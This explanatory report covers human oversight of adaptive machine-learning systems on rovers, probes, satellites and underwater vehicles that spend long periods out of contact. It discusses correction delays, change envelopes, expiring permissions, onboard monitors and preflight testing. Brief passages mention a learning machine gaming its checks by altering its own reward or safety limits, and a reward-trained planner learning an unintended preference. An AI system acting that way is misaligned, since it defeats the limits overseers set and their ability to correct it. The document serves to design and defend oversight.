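# Overseeing adaptive AI systems that spend long periods out of contact

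## Why oversight changes when a learning machine is out of contact

Planetary rovers, deep-space probes, long-range underwater vehicles, small satellites and robots inside contaminated buildings work where people can contact them only occasionally or after a long delay. Many of these machines run software produced by machine learning. A few are adaptive systems, meaning that the software that controls their behaviour, usually a trained model, keeps changing after deployment.

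As with any other machine, people oversee a learning machine that spends time out of contact by deciding what it may do, finding out what it has done, and correcting it when it goes wrong. Ordinary software supervision assumes that somebody can look at an output and step in. Here people can do so only at intervals. The time between two successive opportunities is the contact gap, which can last from a few minutes to several weeks.

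### Slow links and rare ones

Distance is the simplest obstacle, because radio signals cannot travel faster than light. NASA notes, in describing how it commands the Perseverance rover, that Mars can be as far as 250 million miles away. A signal takes about 22 minutes to cross that distance. Greenwood (2026) reported in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* that Voyager 1, a probe NASA launched in 1977, passed one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. A command now takes 24 hours to reach the probe, and the reply takes another 24. Voyager 1 is the extreme case of this delay, although it is not a learning machine, since its software changes only when engineers send a patch.

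A signal also needs a free antenna at each end, pointing the right way. Perseverance sends 99.9% of its science data to orbiters passing overhead, according to NASA JPL, which runs the rover, so most of that data has to wait for an orbiter. One of these relay orbiters, MAVEN, went silent on 6 December 2025, and NASA declared its mission over on 3 June 2026, leaving the others to take on its share.

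Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called a conjunction. Behind the Black's *The three week communications blackout from Mars has begun* gives the Curiosity rover team's dates for the latest one as 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026. Hot gas from the Sun can corrupt a command in transit, so NASA stops sending commands for a couple of weeks and leaves its spacecraft a list of simple tasks beforehand. The spacecraft may still send back some data. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* describes a conjunction with only two days of complete silence. For most of that period, operators could have seen a fault and still had good reason not to send a fix.

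Signals take very little time to reach satellites close to Earth, so contact depends mainly on when a satellite is in view. A low satellite stays above a given ground station's horizon for roughly ten minutes at a time. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of machine learning across groups of satellites, describes the standard way planners record these openings. They keep a contact plan, a list in which each entry gives the two ends of a link, when it opens and closes, how much data it can carry and how long the data takes to arrive. The orbits make these openings more predictable than underwater contact usually is.

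Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio energy over short distances, so underwater vehicles rely mostly on sound. Marine Technology News' *Saltenna Demonstrates Cable-Free Radio Links for Subsea Communication in Recent Paper* (2026) lists the drawbacks of acoustic links as limited bandwidth and latency. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in the sea, so a message takes ten seconds to go 15 kilometres. A satellite link needs an antenna above the water, so a vehicle on a long dive must surface to use one. Most underwater robots lose contact with the surface as soon as they descend, according to *Magnetoelectric antenna aims to boost underwater comms 800 billionfold* (Kardoudi, 2026). The new antenna it describes reaches up to 730 metres, which is useful near a ship or a dock but doesn't help a vehicle far out at sea.

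A vehicle under ice cannot surface to make contact either. In April 2026 a team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested a modem from the Norwegian company Havguard that sends data through ice by magnetic fields. The researchers cut a hole in the ice of a lagoon at Utqiaġvik, Alaska, and lowered in a remotely operated vehicle carrying the transmitter, with the receiver on top of the ice. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Researchers tune Arctic under ice sounds and test through ice communication* reports a rate of about 1.2 kilobytes per second through 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) of ice. At that rate a compact health report would be easy to send, but a one-megabyte photograph would take 14 minutes, and a modest model of ten million parameters, stored at four bytes each, would take more than nine hours. The modem was an early prototype, and the test involved no learning system.

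A probe beneath the surface of an icy moon would have to communicate through kilometres of ice. *Through Ice Acoustic Communication for Ocean Worlds Exploration* (2024) reports preliminary tests in an Alaskan glacier, where acoustic devices frozen into the ice passed data. Such devices are meant to complement the probe's trailing cable, which could break. Robots in nuclear buildings have a similar problem, because thick concrete and steel block radio and a trailing cable can snag.

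### The correction delay

How far away a machine is matters less than how long a mistake can run. The correction delay is the time from a harmful change in behaviour until a human correction takes effect. It consists of waiting for contact, review and signal travel. Waiting and travel each come in twice, once for the data coming down and once for the command going up:

correction delay = wait for downlink + travel + review + wait for uplink + travel

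Suppose a Mars rover has one contact a day, at the same hour, and signals take 22 minutes each way. Its behaviour goes wrong just after Monday's contact closes. Its telemetry, the compact record of its state and outputs, leaves 24 hours later, on Tuesday, and reaches Earth 22 minutes after that. Engineers spend eight hours working out what has happened and preparing a fix. Tuesday's contact is over by then, so they wait a little more than 15 hours to send the fix, which arrives 22 minutes later, as Wednesday's contact opens. The whole process takes 48 hours, of which signal travel accounts for 44 minutes.

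If the change came at a random time of day, the first wait would average 12 hours and the whole delay 36. The fix would still arrive on Wednesday if Mars were closer. Contacts every 12 hours would cut the worst case from 48 hours to 24. With daily contacts, if the review isn't finished by the next one, the rover misbehaves for another day. These figures hold only if the first batch of telemetry shows the fault. A slow decline may take many contacts to show, and the delay is counted from the change itself, not from when someone notices it.

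Reviewing faults on Voyager 1 has taken far longer than the signals take to travel. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying that it takes two days to diagnose anything. That is the minimum, and a fault in November 2023 took months to fix. A failed memory chip had corrupted about 3% of the flight data subsystem, one of the probe's computers, and engineers had to move the affected code around the damage. Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) reports that readable data came back on 20 April 2024. Normal science had resumed by June, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026).

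A similar fault is happening now. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team discovered it on 14 November, and the agency was still diagnosing it on 27 November. The probe is sending a carrier wave with no data on it. Engineers can infer from this that the probe still points at Earth and that its transmitter works (Jspace News, *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage*, 2026), but little else.

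### What changes when a machine learns

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be thousands or billions. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. One step is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error as the parameters vary, and η for the step size. Inference is using the model to produce an output from an input, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

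Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score, called the reward. The model, called a policy, picks actions, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the total reward it can expect. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to spacecraft and rovers.

Inference can look much like learning. Some models keep a running summary of recent observations, so a controller might compensate for a sticking wheel without any change to its parameters. The difference matters a great deal for oversight because tests before departure were run on a particular set of parameters. The results describe the model on board only until those parameters change, though the world around it may have changed sooner.

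Four arrangements are possible, and they differ in when the parameters change and what people get to approve.

| Arrangement | When the parameters change | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Never during use | The model, before departure |
| Model retrained by people and uploaded | During a contact, when operators send a new version | Each new version, before it goes up |
| Model tuned on board with human-approved labels | Between contacts | The examples and their correct answers (the labels), and the tuning procedure |
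| Model that learns continually by itself | At any time, from the machine's own experience | The learning rule and its limits |

A machine that receives its models by upload adapts over its whole life, but between contacts it behaves exactly as a frozen model does. Oversight changes when the machine tunes its model on board, because people control what goes into the training but may not see the resulting model until it has been running for hours. Correct labels offer some protection but don't guarantee a better model, since a handful of new examples can improve performance on one kind of scene and worsen it on another.

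Nearly every model in service today is either frozen or retrained by engineers on the ground. Wang rates the current feasibility of AI on board a single satellite as high, citing flight demonstrations of cloud screening, in which a satellite sorts its own pictures before sending them. Wang rates federated learning, where several satellites train a shared model without pooling their raw data, as only moderately feasible. Both ratings are one author's qualitative judgments. Tuning on board is still experimental, and continual learning without human approval is rare outside simulation. Lu and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2026 and found that the evidence for reinforcement learning in space comes mostly from simulation. Their corpus includes policies that no longer learn once in use, so there is even less flight evidence for machines that keep learning.

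Some of this scarcity is deliberate. Wang rejects unconstrained adaptation in orbit and argues that operators should keep model updates governed and auditable, release them in stages, and be able to reverse them. Even a frozen model can change in orbit, because radiation can flip bits in memory and corrupt data without any outward sign.

### Why approval, live watching and the stop button fail

A human correction can prevent a harm only if it arrives before the harm develops. When Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012, the descent took about seven minutes, but signals took almost 14 minutes to reach Earth (NHPR, 2012). By the time engineers received the first sign that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had already landed or crashed some seven minutes earlier. They could follow the descent through a set of 256 tones, each with a fixed meaning such as an open parachute, but could do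 nothing to affect it. Leaving the rover to land on its own was reasonable in large part because engineers had written and tested the landing software in advance, and it did not learn.

The first problem with approving each action separately is that it takes too long. With a 44-minute round trip, a hundred approvals would take 73 hours even with continuous contact. With one contact a day, they would take a hundred days. Operators can approve a whole day's plan at once, but if the machine is learning, they base their approval on a model that may have changed by the time the plan runs. Suppose the rover in the example above updates its model every ten minutes. It makes 144 updates between Tuesday's telemetry and Wednesday's fix, so the engineers' fix is designed for a version the rover no longer uses.

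Operators cannot watch a machine live when its images take 22 minutes to arrive. A rover moving at four centimetres a second covers about 50 metres before an image reaches Earth, and another 50 before a stop command gets back, so a stop button cannot halt it in time. A stop button also requires that someone notice the problem, that the link be open, and that stopping be safe. A submerged vehicle that cuts its motor may sink or drift under ice.

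Distant human correction is still useful, because many harms are slow. Each Voyager loses about 4 watts of power a year, and in the summer of 2026, as Foust describes, engineers worked out which devices to switch off and which lower-power ones to switch on while keeping the propellant from freezing. A two-day round trip for signals hardly matters for a problem like that. People could handle the slow hazards, but sorting hazards by speed becomes unreliable when the machine learns. A bad update might waste a few pictures or drive the vehicle off a ledge. It may also distort the experience from which the next update learns, so a slow harm could become a fast one during a single contact gap.

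### What moves on board or before departure

Wherever harm can outrun correction, the human tasks have to go somewhere else. People can do some of them before the machine leaves:

- deciding which actions it may take without asking, and setting its change envelope, the changes it may make to itself without new approval;
- testing the model and, if it will go on learning, the learning procedure as well;
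- storing a checkpoint, a complete working copy to which it can return;
- choosing a safe state, a condition it can hold without help until people reach it.

Other tasks need information that exists only during the contact gap, so software on the machine has to carry them out:

- checking each action against safety limits, and changing or replacing the unsafe ones;
- estimating whether the model still works well in conditions that nobody tested;
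- accepting or rejecting each proposed update;
- restoring the checkpoint when an update goes bad;
- entering the safe state after a fault or a missed contact;
- selecting which records to send when the link opens.

Human overseers remain responsible for reviewing those records, making corrections, and deciding whether to widen or narrow the machine's authority before the next gap in contact.

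## Deciding what the machine may do and change between contacts

People have to settle two kinds of authority before an adaptive system leaves. Authority to act covers what it may do in the world, such as steering, drilling or deleting a file. Authority to change covers what it may do to the model that picks those actions. When Lu and colleagues compare learned spacecraft controllers, they record each one's control authority. This term covers only authority to act, since it means the commands or mission decisions a controller can alter.

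A machine can have wide freedom to act but little freedom to change itself, or the reverse. Perseverance's onboard planner rearranges the rover's day but does not learn. A satellite might retrain its cloud filter every hour, but if the filter can only set the order in which pictures are sent, a bad update wastes little more than some contact time.

### Sorting actions by the speed of the loss

For authority to act, designers can work through four steps:

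1. List every action the software can command.
2. Mark the actions that people could not undo afterwards.
3. Estimate the loss time, the shortest time in which a wrong choice could do lasting damage.
4. Compare the loss time with the correction delay.

If the loss time is longer than the correction delay, people can still step in, so designers can approve the action in advance. If the loss time is shorter but onboard software can check the action against a limit, the machine may act within that limit. If no such limit exists, designers should forbid the action unless the mission would be pointless without it.

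The second step takes some judgment. *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard for uncrewed spacecraft, gives a strict definition of irreversible harm. It comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which space agencies and industry associations write common rules. Under the standard, a spacecraft function is permanently degraded when neither the main equipment nor any backup can perform it for the rest of the mission. So if a satellite wears out one of its reaction wheels, which spin to turn it, and switches to a spare, the function is not permanently degraded, although the next failure may make it so.

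Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues are more cautious in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*. Their software may take only actions that are reversible or have limited, well-understood consequences. They rule out a permanent switch to a backup wheel, but later list switching to a backup wheel among the responses with no irreversible side effects. These statements can both be true if somebody can switch back, but a list of permissions has to specify whether it means a permanent switch or a reversible one. Their evidence comes from simulation with a planner trained beforehand, and the component that would choose between responses had been designed but not built.

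### An underwater vehicle with a 72-hour gap

Autosub Long Range, an 800-kilogram underwater vehicle from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, provides realistic figures for an example. It travels at 2.5 km/h and can operate for more than a month, according to *Autosub Long Range AUV Deployments Beneath the Ronne and Filchner Ice Shelves* by McPhail, Templeton and colleagues. Its 2018 missions under the Antarctic ice lasted a day or two, and the paper describes no learning component.

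Suppose a similar vehicle had an adaptive controller and a contact gap of 72 hours. It would travel 180 km between contacts and, at one decision every ten seconds, make 25,920 decisions before anyone could reply. As with the Mars rover, the correction delay could span two gaps, which here would be 144 hours and 360 km of travel.

With so many decisions, even a rare error becomes likely. If the controller makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 decisions, and the errors are independent, it has a 7.5% chance of making none in the gap's 25,920 decisions (0.9999 to the power 25,920). For a 99% chance, the rate would have to be about one in 2.6 million. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads one ice ridge will probably misread the next. The average rate therefore doesn't reliably predict the number of errors in any single dive.

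Loss times on the same vehicle vary widely. The vehicle moves about seven metres between decisions, so it would reach an ice wall 100 metres ahead in 144 seconds, after about 14 decisions. If the controller uses 10% too much power for the whole gap, it wastes only about seven hours' worth of a month's charge. The table sorts some of the vehicle's actions and gives illustrative loss times.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Loss time | Authority |
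|---|---|---|---|
| Measure more or less often | Mostly | Weeks, as the battery drains | Pre-approved |
| Change heading or depth | Yes, unless the vehicle hits something | Minutes | Bounded by distance from ice and seabed |
| Extend the route | Yes, while it has the charge to return | Hours to days | Bounded by an energy reserve |
| Delete data it has not sent | No | None | Forbidden until operators confirm receipt |
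| Drop emergency ballast under ice | No | Minutes, as it floats up against the ice | Forbidden to the learned controller |

The energy reserve is needed because a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. Each turn away from home is harmless until the battery can no longer power the trip back. A vehicle 180 km out needs 72 hours to return in still water. Against a current of 0.5 km/h it needs 90 hours, and McPhail and colleagues met strong currents under the ice. The limit therefore has to apply to the total of all steps so far, with an allowance for bad conditions, as well as to each step.

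Space missions now mostly practise what *Space AI* (2025) calls "conservative autonomy", in which software chooses targets or adjusts measurements within bounds that people have authorised. AEGIS, a program on Mars rovers, picks rocks for closer study according to priorities that scientists set. PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance, uses its early readings to select where on a rock to spend more time. A wrong choice in either case wastes measurement time. Neither system rewrites its own model during the mission.

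Operators still have to allow some fast, irreversible actions. The OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, for example, had to guide itself down to touch the asteroid Bennu and collect a sample. ECSS requires two separate commands, one to arm and one to execute, for functions that could permanently damage a mission. Operators could adapt this rule by sending the arming command during a contact and letting the machine execute later, within a set period and under specified conditions.

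Training a model to avoid forbidden actions does not guarantee that it will never take them. Lu and colleagues point out that penalties in the reward discourage violations but do not prevent them, and that methods that limit violations only on average still allow them on individual runs. Designers can instead remove the forbidden options before the policy chooses, a technique called action masking. But masking does not determine which of the remaining actions the policy will prefer. Ludwig and colleagues trained a planner to photograph strips of ground and rewarded it only for each strip's priority. It learned to avoid long strips because they took more time for the same reward, a problem that a list of forbidden actions would not have caught.

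### The change envelope

The Center for Space Policy and Strategy's *Assuring Operations of Autonomous Systems* describes aerospace systems that can routinely upgrade themselves without human intervention. A change envelope limits these upgrades in advance by specifying which parameters may change, by how much, how often and on what data.

Which parameters should be adjustable depends on what the machine has to adapt to. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) says that new sensors may require changes to a model's interface, while changes in inertia or contact may require adapting the policy or its model of how the robot moves. The paper also points to low-rank adaptation, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Engineers freeze W and add the product of two smaller grids, B (1,000 by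 4) and A (4 by 1,000), so the layer becomes W + BA. Training can then adjust 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

Those 8,000 numbers can still change the model's behaviour completely if they grow large enough, so the envelope also needs a limit on distance:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε‖θ₀‖

Here θ is the current set of parameters, θ₀ the set that people last approved, ‖·‖ the overall size of a set of numbers, and ε the permitted fraction. The distance has to be measured from the approved version, not the previous one, because small updates can add up. A vehicle that updates every ten minutes makes 432 updates in 72 hours. If the only limit were that each update may move the parameters by 0.1% of their approved size, the total change could reach 43% if every update went in the same direction, though it would be only about 2% if the directions were random.

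The distance between two models' parameters is an imperfect measure of how differently they behave, because a tiny parameter change can reverse a close decision. Designers can add a second limit, such as requiring the updated model to give nearly the same outputs as the approved one on a stored set of scenes.

How often the model may change depends on what people can review. If it updates once per gap, they can examine every version before the next appears, but a vehicle that bends a fin on the first day can't wait until the third to compensate. The envelope could allow frequent small corrections to a few steering parameters and hold everything else fixed until contact. Some spacecraft already do something like this without machine learning. They estimate on board how far their gyroscopes have drifted, and ECSS requires that operators be able to override the estimate with their own value,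 which then stays in use until they switch back to the on-board estimate.

ECSS allows autonomous processes to use only valid readings, which excludes old values from a sensor that is now off. A learning machine needs stricter rules on data, because three days of valid readings over flat seabed could train it to behave badly over steep terrain.

The machine must not be able to change its reward, its safety limits, the software that checks those limits or the envelope itself. Otherwise it could satisfy a limit by moving it. ECSS already requires failure detection to be independent of the normal control functions, and it requires monitoring settings to be protected even from accidental changes by operators.

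The two authorities also affect each other, because designers grant authority to act based on tests, and an update can make those tests out of date. Designers can give an updated model narrower permissions until people have reviewed it. For example, the approved controller might be allowed to steer as close as 100 metres to the ice, but an updated one no closer than 200 metres. A regulator asked to approve future changes in advance would need the same limits in writing.

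### What the European autonomy levels leave out

ECSS grades how much of a mission a spacecraft can run by itself on four levels.

| Level | Who decides what happens |
|---|---|
| E1 | People control normal operations in real time, with a few stored commands for safety |
| E2 | People write the schedule, and the spacecraft carries it out |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts its operations to events, using procedures stored on board |
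| E4 | People set goals, and the spacecraft replans to meet them |

These levels describe the software's authority to act but don't cover whether the software itself changes. A planner with a frozen model could reach E4, and a camera controller that retrains itself every night could run within an E2 schedule. The current edition, which replaced one from 2008, doesn't mention learning in its requirements for onboard autonomy.

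Some of those requirements would still help. Operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, so if engineers build learning as a separate function, operators can freeze the model and leave everything else running. Other requirements become hard to meet. ECSS requires telemetry to include every parameter used in autonomous operations, and gives thresholds and biases as examples. For a model with ten million parameters, the 432 versions from one 72-hour gap would add up to 17 gigabytes of telemetry.

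ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges part of the gap, describing the existing software quality requirements as suited to deterministic control algorithms and not adapted to learning systems. It also classifies applications by whether they learn during operation. It treats this separately from safety criticality and complexity of function, which it uses to derive autonomy. The handbook offers guidelines rather than requirements and excludes the most critical class of software. A chart of ECSS documents (ECSS, 2025) lists a machine learning standard whose title covers engineering, verification and validation.

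### Authority that expires

Designers can also make a permission lapse unless people renew it at contact. If the link fails for good, a machine with a bad model stops using that permission after a known time. The renewal should be a specific command that names the model version people have reviewed, since otherwise any routine message would renew the permission for a model nobody had reviewed. The timer also has to keep its count through a restart, or a crash would renew the permission.

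The closest thing to an expiry in the ECSS standard is a timer that starts a recovery when no command has arrived for a period that operators set. Its purpose is different, though, because it is meant to deal with a possible fault, and the recovery may involve reconfiguring the radio. The standard otherwise expects spacecraft to carry on. For deep-space missions it suggests at least ten days of normal operations without contact, plus the longest conjunction, which comes to about a month for a Mars mission with a three-week conjunction. Permission to learn could expire sooner than that without defeating the requirement, but permission for routine work could not.

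Contact is often late for reasons unrelated to the machine. If the underwater vehicle's permissions lapse at 72 hours and a storm keeps its ship away for another day, the vehicle loses a day's work. Two such delays among the ten contacts in a 30-day mission would waste about 7% of it. Setting the timer to 96 hours avoids this loss, but lets a bad model make 8,640 more decisions when the link has failed.

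Permissions can lapse one at a time. The vehicle might stop learning at 72 hours, stop entering new areas at 96 and head for its recovery point at 144, while the functions it needs to keep operating never expire. Once it stops learning, it could run either its latest model or the approved one. The latest may contain the harmful change, but the approved one lacks what the vehicle has learned about its bent fin. The machine also needs a safe state to enter once everything else has lapsed.

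### How wide to set the limits

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving spacecraft far more freedom to adapt. NASA explored Mars with 22 missions over several decades, each building on the last. Saturn's moons are about ten years' travel away, so the same approach there would take centuries, and a single spacecraft has to cope with whatever it finds. Designs based on expectations have often failed on arrival. Perseverance's first rock core crumbled to powder, and the heat probe on the InSight lander never reached its planned depth. Tight limits on what a spacecraft may do without approval also waste time that a short mission can't spare. A proposed battery-powered lander for Jupiter's moon Europa would be out of contact for more than 42 hours in every 84, so if it waited for approval each time, it would spend half its life waiting.

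The argument for tight limits is that operators cannot correct a vehicle once it is lost. Caution has drawbacks too. Ludwig and colleagues note that a satellite can lose days or weeks when it enters safe mode, a protective state in which its instruments usually stop working. But operators can recover from that delay.

Suppose wider authority would gain the underwater vehicle ten hours of useful survey per gap, at some added risk of losing it. By a rough calculation, with 27 days of work left (648 hours), the gain is worth an added risk of up to 1.5%. With three days left, it is worth nearly 14%. Operators should therefore loosen the limits towards the end, at least for a probe they won't recover, since a vehicle they plan to reuse is still valuable on the last day. The risk is hard to estimate, especially for a model that will have changed by the time the risk arises.

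Ono and colleagues' examples support letting a machine act on its own more strongly than they support letting it change itself. When Bennu turned out to be much rockier than expected, the OSIRIS-REx mission replaced its laser-based navigation for the touchdown with an experimental method that used images. The original plan had failed, but the team had time to change it before the descent. A surprise justifies self-change only when the machine has to respond within the correction delay and none of the behaviours people have already approved would work.

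The proposed missions would begin with simple, low-risk tasks such as taking pictures from orbit, and move on to drilling once the spacecraft had more data about the terrain. Operators could widen the machine's authority in the same order, after reviewing what it did during each period out of contact. Its authority to change itself should widen more slowly, because a bad update can affect every action that follows it.

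## Testing and approving the machine before it leaves

How much authority people can safely give a machine depends on how well they know its behaviour, and they have to learn most of that before it departs. Engineers mainly test conventional spacecraft software by checking that it runs correctly on the flight computer, often by feeding it recorded data. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for a controller produced by machine learning. They describe a "trust gap" in which operators distrust learned controllers because few have been tested thoroughly, and that distrust limits the chances to test them. Mathematical proof offers little help so far, because current methods can prove how a neural network will behave only on small problems over short periods.

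### Closed-loop tests

Recorded data does not change with the controller's commands. If the controller turns a satellite two degrees too far, the next recorded reading does not reflect the error, so the controller is never tested in the situation its mistake would have created. In a closed-loop test, a simulator applies each command to a model of the satellite, calculates how the satellite would move, and sends the controller the sensor readings that would result.

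A faulty controller might multiply its pointing error by 1.1 at every step instead of shrinking it. If the error starts at 0.1 degrees, it grows to 0.11 degrees after one step, which would pass almost any check. After 50 steps in a closed loop, it is nearly 12 degrees.

Hobbs and colleagues close the loop at every stage of their test sequence, which brings in more real equipment as it goes on.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
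|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the controller's software | Poor design, and rare combinations of conditions that defeat the controller |
| Detailed simulation | The same, with a model that engineers have checked against spacecraft data | Interactions between subsystems, such as a wheel reaching its limit |
| Flight processor in the loop | The onboard computer | Errors in timing and in the format of messages |
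| Flight hardware in the loop | The computer, control board, and some wheels or sensors | Faulty connections, and how real parts respond to commands |
| Flight | Everything | Whether the ground tests resembled the real thing |

Before flight, engineers can also mount a mock-up on a robot arm or drone that copies the satellite's motion. These machines never follow a path perfectly, which helps the test because the controller has to cope with the errors. At a scale of one to 1,000, an arm that is off by a centimetre gives the controller a ten-metre error.

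### A neural network that steered a CubeSat

Hobbs and colleagues took a neural network through this sequence and then flew it on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of six 10-centimetre cubes. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose each new orientation, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried out the turn. Engineers trained the network beforehand by reinforcement learning, and its weights stayed fixed in orbit.

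The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight hardware, which included a twin of the satellite's control board. They left out the robots because the network did not have to interpret images. The processor tests exposed two problems that the simulations had missed. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software was calculating the target orientations incorrectly. The team had not yet added deliberate faults to the hardware tests, so they do not show how the network would perform with a jammed wheel or a broken sensor.

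In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from the target as the Sun approached and kept it outside the 45-degree limit. The satellite's orientation mostly stayed within five degrees of the ground test results, but differed more while it settled after big turns. However, the engineers made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They consider exact prediction nearly impossible because nobody knows the starting state precisely enough days or weeks ahead. Preflight tests are better at showing trends and the likely range of performance.

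The team also tried a performance monitor called BetterNet. They used simulated runs to fit a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to estimate its chance of meeting both requirements. A separate score shows how much current conditions differ from those in the simulations. On the flight data, the performance predicted by BetterNet began to fall at about 900 seconds, giving nearly six minutes' warning before the sensor drifted beyond its 30-degree limit at about 1,250 seconds. The separate score stayed low, meaning that the simulations had covered similar conditions.

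This is encouraging, but the network may not have caused the failure that the monitor predicted. The sensor must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun and within 30 degrees of the target, which is impossible when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target. If that happened here, no controller could have met both limits, and a simple calculation of the Sun's path might have given the same warning. We also can't estimate the monitor's false alarm rate from one correct warning.

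The flight is almost certainly the one the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced on 28 July 2026. AFRL (2026) described a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that operators uploaded to an orbiting CubeSat and that controlled its orientation within a single orbit while avoiding hazards. Hobbs and colleagues, one of whom works at AFRL, trace their controller to the laboratory's research programme on satellite servicing, which *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes. The two accounts of the flight don't mention each other, but their details match.

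AFRL adds that the monitor ran in shadow mode, as did the runtime assurance software, which can override unsafe commands. Engineers recorded what both would have done, but neither could intervene. Hobbs and colleagues left the runtime assurance results to a later paper. The flight therefore shows that a learned controller can steer a satellite after careful testing, but not that onboard safeguards could have rescued the satellite if the controller had failed.

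### When the model will keep changing

Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move from frozen models to regular uploads of retrained models, which engineers can still test before uploading, and only later to onboard training. Their paper does not cover how to verify onboard training. Such training would leave less time to test each update before it takes effect, so safety would depend heavily on onboard monitors and limits.

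Engineers can still test the learning procedure before departure. They would have to let the machine learn throughout each simulated mission, because a short test of the starting model would miss a failure that develops only after hundreds of updates. They would then have to examine both the machine's behaviour and its final models. The simulated missions should include misleading experiences, such as a long run of flat seabed before a ridge.

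The number of runs this takes depends on how rare a failure has to be. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has at least a 99% chance of getting through a 72-hour gap safely, operators need 299 independent runs without a failure, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. Run back to back in real time, these would take almost two and a half years. A simulator running 1,000 times faster would finish in under a day, but tests on the real processor usually can't run that fast. Eight hardware tests without a failure would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 31%. Hardware tests are good for finding mistakes in how the parts fit together, but engineers need simulation to estimate rare failures, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

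### Estimating the chance of losing a vehicle

Operators of a vehicle with a short history can also ask experts how dangerous its past faults were. The National Oceanography Centre did this for Autosub3, a 3.6-tonne underwater vehicle, before sending it beneath Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. Only two autonomous vehicles had attempted missions under an ice shelf, and their operators had lost both. Autosub3 followed routes that people had set and was not an adaptive system.

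Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, gave ten experts descriptions of 63 faults from the vehicle's past. They asked how likely each fault would be to cause its loss in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Eight experts answered the main questionnaire, which is why Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, count eight. Each expert also rated their own confidence from one to five, and the researchers used these ratings as weights in an average:

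p = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here pᵢ is one expert's probability of loss and wᵢ is that expert's confidence. The experts' answers could differ widely. For one fault, in which the vehicle had failed to home in on a signal and headed off out of control, they put the chance of losing it under an ice shelf at anywhere from 1% to 90%, with a weighted average of 48%. Another method, which combines the answers by multiplying them, gave 24%. The researchers rejected it because a single answer of zero overrides all the others, which would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

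Some of the experts' disagreement came from misreading. Two experts rated loose steering surfaces as high risk because they assumed the problem went unnoticed or was discovered mid-mission, when the crew had found and fixed it on deck. Other differences reflected temperament or experience, so the researchers built separate models for optimists and pessimists.

They then estimated how the chance of survival, S, falls with distance r:

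S(r) = ∏ (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ), over all faults that occurred before distance r

Pᵢ is the experts' combined probability that fault i would cause a loss, and nᵢ is the number of records in the vehicle's history that reach at least as far as that fault. If a fault with a 40% chance of causing a loss occurred at 30 km, and 20 records reach that far, survival falls by 2% at that point.

The scientists proposed a minimum set of missions and a fuller one, each with and without sea ice in front of the glacier. The centre's director, as the vehicle's responsible owner, set the highest acceptable chance of loss for each. In the table, the first figure in each range comes from the optimists' model and the second from the pessimists'.

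| Planned missions | Estimated chance of loss | Director's limit | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Full set, sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

Every estimate exceeded the director's limits, so the engineers redesigned a part that had failed and planned to run the vehicle for some distance before each mission in water where the ship could recover it. The initial run helps because faults tended to appear early. In the optimists' model, survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only two in the next 70. With both measures, the estimates met the limits. However, Brito and colleagues calculated the distances for these monitored runs from the optimists' model alone, and for ice shelves only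 two of the eight experts were optimists. They also assumed that the vehicle would first complete some missions successfully. The pessimists' model might have led to a different decision.

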